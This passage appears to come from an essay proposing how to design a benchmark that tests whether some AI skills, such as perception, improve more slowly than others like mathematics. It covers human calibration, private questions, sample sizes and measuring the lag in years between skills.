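To find out whether some skills improve more slowly than others, researchers would have to choose the skills before seeing how models perform on them. The list should include mathematics and code, but also tasks companies have little reason to train for, such as following a rope through a tangle. The questions for each skill should range from ones nearly every adult can answer to ones most experts get wrong, so that scores don't get stuck near 0% or 100%.

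The same large sample of adults would answer questions on every skill, with specialists for the hardest. Their answers would put all the skills on a common human scale and help find mistakes in the answer key. Each year researchers would add new private questions, keep some unpublished old ones, and give both sets to old and new models with the same harness and number of attempts. A method like Epoch's could then link scores across years, but it would estimate a separate capability for each skill instead of one for everything.

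The test would have to be large. When a model scores about 50% on 1,600 questions, the standard error is 1.25 percentage points. Comparing the yearly gains on two skills involves four such scores, so the standard error of the difference between the gains is 2.5 points. With 1,600 questions per skill each year, researchers could therefore only just distinguish a gain of 10 points from one of 15. Giving the same questions to both years' models would reduce the number needed. Two of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index have fewer than 70 questions.

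Companies would also have to disclose how much training they had devoted to each skill. Otherwise, the test could show that perception was improving slowly, but not whether this was because perception was hard to improve or because companies had devoted little training to it.

The clearest result to report would be the number of years by which one skill lags another. Suppose perception trailed mathematics by two years in 2027. If it still trailed by two years in 2030, it would be making the same progress two years later. If the lag had shrunk, perception would be catching up. If the lag had grown by a year every year, perception would have stopped improving.
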